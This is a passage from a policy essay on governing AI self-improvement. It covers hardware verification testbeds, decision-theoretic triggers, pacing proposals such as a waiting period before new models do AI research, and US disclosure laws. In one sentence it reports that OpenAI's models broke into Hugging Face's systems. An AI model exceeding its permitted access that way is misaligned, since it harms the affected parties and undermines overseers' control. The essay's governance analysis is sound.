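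Once the components worked, the consortium would help build a fully verifiable data centre to test whether they work together at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agencies and other experts would look for weaknesses. IFP also wants DARPA, the defence research agency, to fund complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science.

IFP admits that US government involvement could make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks starting quickly matters more. The risk is considerable for any agreement with China, because a government is unlikely to rely on equipment that its rival designed and tested alone. IFP separately recommends that the US and China begin discussing which verification technologies they would use. The closest equivalent to the 1988 experiment would be a small cluster in each country that the other country could test with its own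 instruments.

### What engineers have built so far

Work on real hardware has begun on a small scale. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting verification equipment to two servers with 16 H100 chips in total, while the institute continues to use its cluster for ordinary work. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded.

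The project follows several of the rules for a fair trial. Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute's security team tries to break it. That team writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance, and both sides agreed before testing to publish the results even if they are bad. Lucid also published its targets, which include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. The targets don't include a maximum rate of false alarms.

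Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000 chips. The system also cannot verify anything about chips that lack the equipment. Within 18 months, Lucid aims to have a complete system that outside experts have tried to break.

Amodo is building a pilot system that reruns samples of AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its review of the field, which Lucid Computing cites, found good progress on the algorithms for this approach but much less on turning them into a secure, working system. Adversarial testing of the approach had not started. Lucid offers researchers free use of a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one cabinet there and doesn't guarantee any AI chips.

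None of these verification methods is ready for an international agreement. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), December 1, 2026) concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David disclaims expertise, but IFP reached much the same view in August. Better tools would let data centres stay open for permitted work, making a pause far less costly.

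### A fire drill for decision-makers

A reliable warning is of little use if nobody knows how to respond to it. In its May research agenda, Anthropic asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a tabletop exercise that tests the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The agenda doesn't report that anyone has run one. It also asks what communication channels a crisis would require, and gives the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as an example. Jack Clark told Axios that rival nations had found ways to talk about nuclear weapons and would need to do the same for AI.

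A useful drill would borrow from the planted-violation trials. The organisers would prepare several scenarios, including some in which the apparent explosion was a temporary spurt or a measurement error, because participants who knew that every drill contained a real emergency would learn only to react. Evidence would arrive gradually, with gaps where a company had withheld something, and participants would record their decisions and reasons before learning whether the explosion was real.

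The organisers could then measure how long each decision took, how often participants missed a real acceleration and how often they acted on a false one. They could also test whether officials understand the evidence. If an alarm came from the method in the earlier example, with a 5% rate of violations, participants should give it about a one-in-three chance of being real. A minister who ignored the alarm or treated it as near-certain would need better advice before a real crisis.

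Such a drill could also reveal practical problems that tests of sensors would miss. The official with the authority to act might not have clearance to see the evidence, a company's board might be unable to meet for several days, or nobody might have the right phone number. One drill is enough to find problems like these, though even several would be far too few to estimate how often governments would make the right decision.

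## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act on

The standard of proof should depend on the action being considered, because the harm from acting on a false claim and the harm from ignoring a true one differ from one action to another. If an official thinks an alarm has a one-in-three chance of being real, that is enough to ask a company for some records, but probably not enough to close its data centres. Courts make a similar distinction when they decide a claim for damages on the balance of probabilities but require much stronger proof before sending anyone to prison.

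### Two officials who disagree

Suppose two officials are judging a claim that AI research at one company has begun to speed itself up. The sceptic gives it a 5% chance of being true, and the other official gives it 50%. An evaluator then tests the claim with a method that returns a positive result for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the result is positive. That result is four times as likely if the claim is true, so each official should multiply their odds by four. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, and the other official's rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%.

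Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *M* the cost of failing to act on a true claim and *F* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If *M* is nine times *F*, each official should act once their probability is above 10%. Before the evidence arrived, the sceptic was below that threshold and would have been right not to act. Both officials are now above it and should act, even though the evidence widened the gap between their probabilities from 45 percentage points to 63.

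A costlier measure raises *F*, and then they part ways. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Measure | Cost of missing a true claim, relative to acting on a false one | Act above | Sceptic (17%) | Other official (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly confidential reports | 9 times | 10% | Acts | Acts |
| A 90-day wait before new models do AI research | 3 times | 25% | Doesn't act | Acts |
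| A halt to frontier training | Equal | 50% | Doesn't act | Acts |
| A permanent ban | One ninth | 90% | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |

If the results are independent, a second one of the same strength would raise the sceptic's probability to 46%, still just short of supporting a halt. A third would raise it to 77%, which is enough to support one.

*M* should include only the harm that the measure would prevent. If monthly reports would prevent a third of the harm assumed in the first row, the ratio falls from nine to three, and the sceptic should no longer support them. People who argue that a danger is so great that almost any response is worthwhile often leave out this adjustment.

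### Writing a trigger

Officials can choose these numbers before a crisis by agreeing on a trigger, a finding that sets off a stated action. If they wait, they will have to choose in a hurry, with companies lobbying them. A complete trigger has six parts. The table gives an example of an early-warning level, which sets off less burdensome measures, and an action level, which sets off more burdensome ones.

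| Part | Early-warning level | Action level |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Rate of progress on a named capabilities index, including unreleased models, compared with a named earlier period | The same, plus an estimate of how much of the speed-up comes from AI |
| Level | 1.5 times the earlier rate | 2.5 times the earlier rate, with AI causing most of the increase |
| Evaluator | One outside team with high access | Two teams that reach their conclusions separately |
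| Deadline | A report within 30 days of the end of each quarter | The same, and the action starts a week after the report |
| Action | Monthly confidential reports to the government | A 90-day wait before any new model does AI research |
| Condition for lifting it | Two quarters in a row below 1.3 times | The wait ends after two quarters below 2 times, or once the evaluators find the company's safeguards adequate |

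The early-warning level should be lower than the speed-up that worries people, because measurements are noisy. In the earlier example of six models released over a year, scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and the measured slope has a standard error of 3.6 points. A trigger set at twice the old rate would miss half of the companies whose true rate had doubled. A trigger at 1.5 times the old rate would miss only about 2% of them, and would go off for about 2% of companies that had not sped up. These error rates account only for scatter in the scores. METR's estimate for Anthropic also depended heavily on its assumptions, so whoever sets a trigger has to fix those assumptions in advance.

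The threshold for lifting a measure should be lower than the threshold for starting it, or small fluctuations will switch it on and off. Officials also have to decide what happens if nobody can agree. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, the US commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. To extend the suspension, the government would have to show that the danger continues. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests the opposite default, in which an agency could stop companies that break certain rules from deploying further models until they correct the violation. Automatic expiry suits measures that would do a lot of damage if the alarm were false.

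Anthropic's framework also includes an option that would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions but leave the agency unable to respond to a danger that nobody had thought to list.

### If-then pacing

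IFP builds its version of pacing around such thresholds. If automated research passes a level that careful analysis has linked to severe risks, the government would encourage companies to move researchers and chips to other work. They could make AI safer, help society withstand its dangers or spread existing AI more widely. IFP does not think that automation justifies this today. For now, it recommends preparatory measures that meet five criteria:

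1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the risks never appear.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.
5. They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion keeps *F* small, so even the sceptic at 17% could support a measure that meets it. IFP points out that the if-then structure also makes compromise easier between people who disagree about how much acceleration is possible. Someone who thinks progress will never triple in speed gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

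IFP's proposal is still far from a working trigger. It leaves CAISI to set the thresholds, and crossing one would only lead officials to consider moving resources. IFP also opposes legally requiring companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, so the measurements would depend largely on what companies volunteered. Placing CAISI staff inside the companies, as IFP suggests, would help if the companies let them see the relevant data.

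### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei called for slower progress in September. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under this proposal, the government could block internal training as well as public releases. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the investor and blogger Parekh (2026) says this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

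The speed limit is a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen it. The wait would put a legal minimum on what Ord calls the generation time. Even if training took no time, a chain of models, each helping to build the next, could grow by at most about six models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

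The proposal doesn't require proof that research has accelerated, since the wait would apply to every much stronger model. But somebody would have to define "much stronger". Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. In the forecasting model of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait would be more useful for testing each AI model before using it in AI research than for postponing an intelligence explosion.

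Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation by about two weeks, and that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the offer. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the decisive period takes six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

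#### Why not a pause

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Both expect AI to become dangerous if companies develop it carelessly, so better evidence of acceleration would not settle their argument. If China raced ahead during an American pause, the pause would do more harm and prevent less, which raises *F* and lowers *M*. If making very capable AI safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, a domestic slowdown of a few months would prevent little harm. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether China would agree to a deal and how long the safety research will take.

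Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to slow companies down. Amodei would block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, which would reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. With a threshold, officials must judge whether safeguards are good enough, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about that. A cap is simpler, but companies could label research as something else to avoid the cap, and a badly designed cap would also slow safety research.

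A California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories could spend on recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the cap every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would also require minimum spending on safety and security and a delay before new models can do AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year ago, when he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. The risk of bad implementation is part of *F*, and he accepts more of it because *p* has risen.

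### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses with small custom models cannot.

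Rules that apply to every developer would burden small companies most. If compliance cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, and many start-ups would have to close. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company covered because of its revenue would then pay at most 4% of that revenue. SB 27 would cover just five laboratories. Such exemptions would leave some risks unaddressed, because small models can also be dangerous, especially ones that users can download and modify.

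An exemption doesn't stop large companies from influencing the agency that sets thresholds or licenses evaluators. In September, the political scientist Karpf (2026) raised a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should regulate itself and noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection, since it would have Congress make the rules binding and would give the government the power to block models. The agency's independence would depend on details that nobody has written yet, such as who appoints its leaders and who pays the evaluators.

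Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability. Under liability, officials don't have to predict anything, because a court rules after the harm has happened. For the same reason, liability is a poor defence against a harm too large for any company to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and says that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

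### Whether anyone could write good standards yet

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball accepts that automated research could lead to anything from more frequent new models to an intelligence explosion. But he opposes government safety standards for now. He thinks officials would probably design them badly and make safety practices worse, and that advanced AI will soon change which standards are possible and desirable.

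Ball proposes private expert bodies, overseen by federal agencies, that would check whether companies keep their published promises. California and New York already require companies to publish safety frameworks, but Ball says neither state can verify that companies follow them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI safety group accused it of breaking California's law, and the two sides had no trusted body to settle the dispute. Verification could come through legislation, or insurers could make it a condition of covering a company's liability. Ball warns that such bodies could become too expensive for new companies, grow too friendly to the industry or do only superficial checks. He also discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, which could benefit if insurers required verification.

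Ball's proposal needs little proof of acceleration, because checking a company's promises is a small burden compared with restricting its research. But a company could pass every check by promising very little. Ball also wrote early in 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so waiting for better standards may be riskier than it seemed then. Even if he is right that officials should not yet write detailed safety standards, his verifiers could still serve as the evaluators in an if-then trigger.

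### What the law requires companies to disclose

None of the US state laws below requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how much faster its models are improving. The federal bills come closer, but Congress has not passed them.

| Law or bill | What companies have to disclose, or would have to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of models | In force |
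| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of compliance with its safety-framework rules | Passed |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Reports on internal models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research | Introduced in June 2026 |
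| California SB 27 | Monthly safety reports, with independent verification | Introduced on December 7, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and serious incidents for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force, but may not cover models used only internally |

IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The FRONTIER Act has stronger penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day according to a summary by Trahan's office (2026), but it covers catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering recursive self-improvement, but it applies to a model that has shown this ability "when unprompted", which could exclude the usual case of researchers telling the model what to work on.

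The EU's AI Act has no reporting rule specifically for research automation. New EU rules on strict product liability start on December 9, but they deal with compensation for harm. The UK appears to have no comparable disclosure law.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Representative Ro Khanna plans a federal bill that would ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). California lawmakers have introduced a temporary moratorium, SB 11. Either measure would need a precise definition of self-improvement and a test for when the safeguards were good enough to lift it. The definition is needed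 because companies use the term loosely.

Federal bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead blocked state rules without requiring companies to report on automated research, officials could lose the measurements that a trigger depends on.
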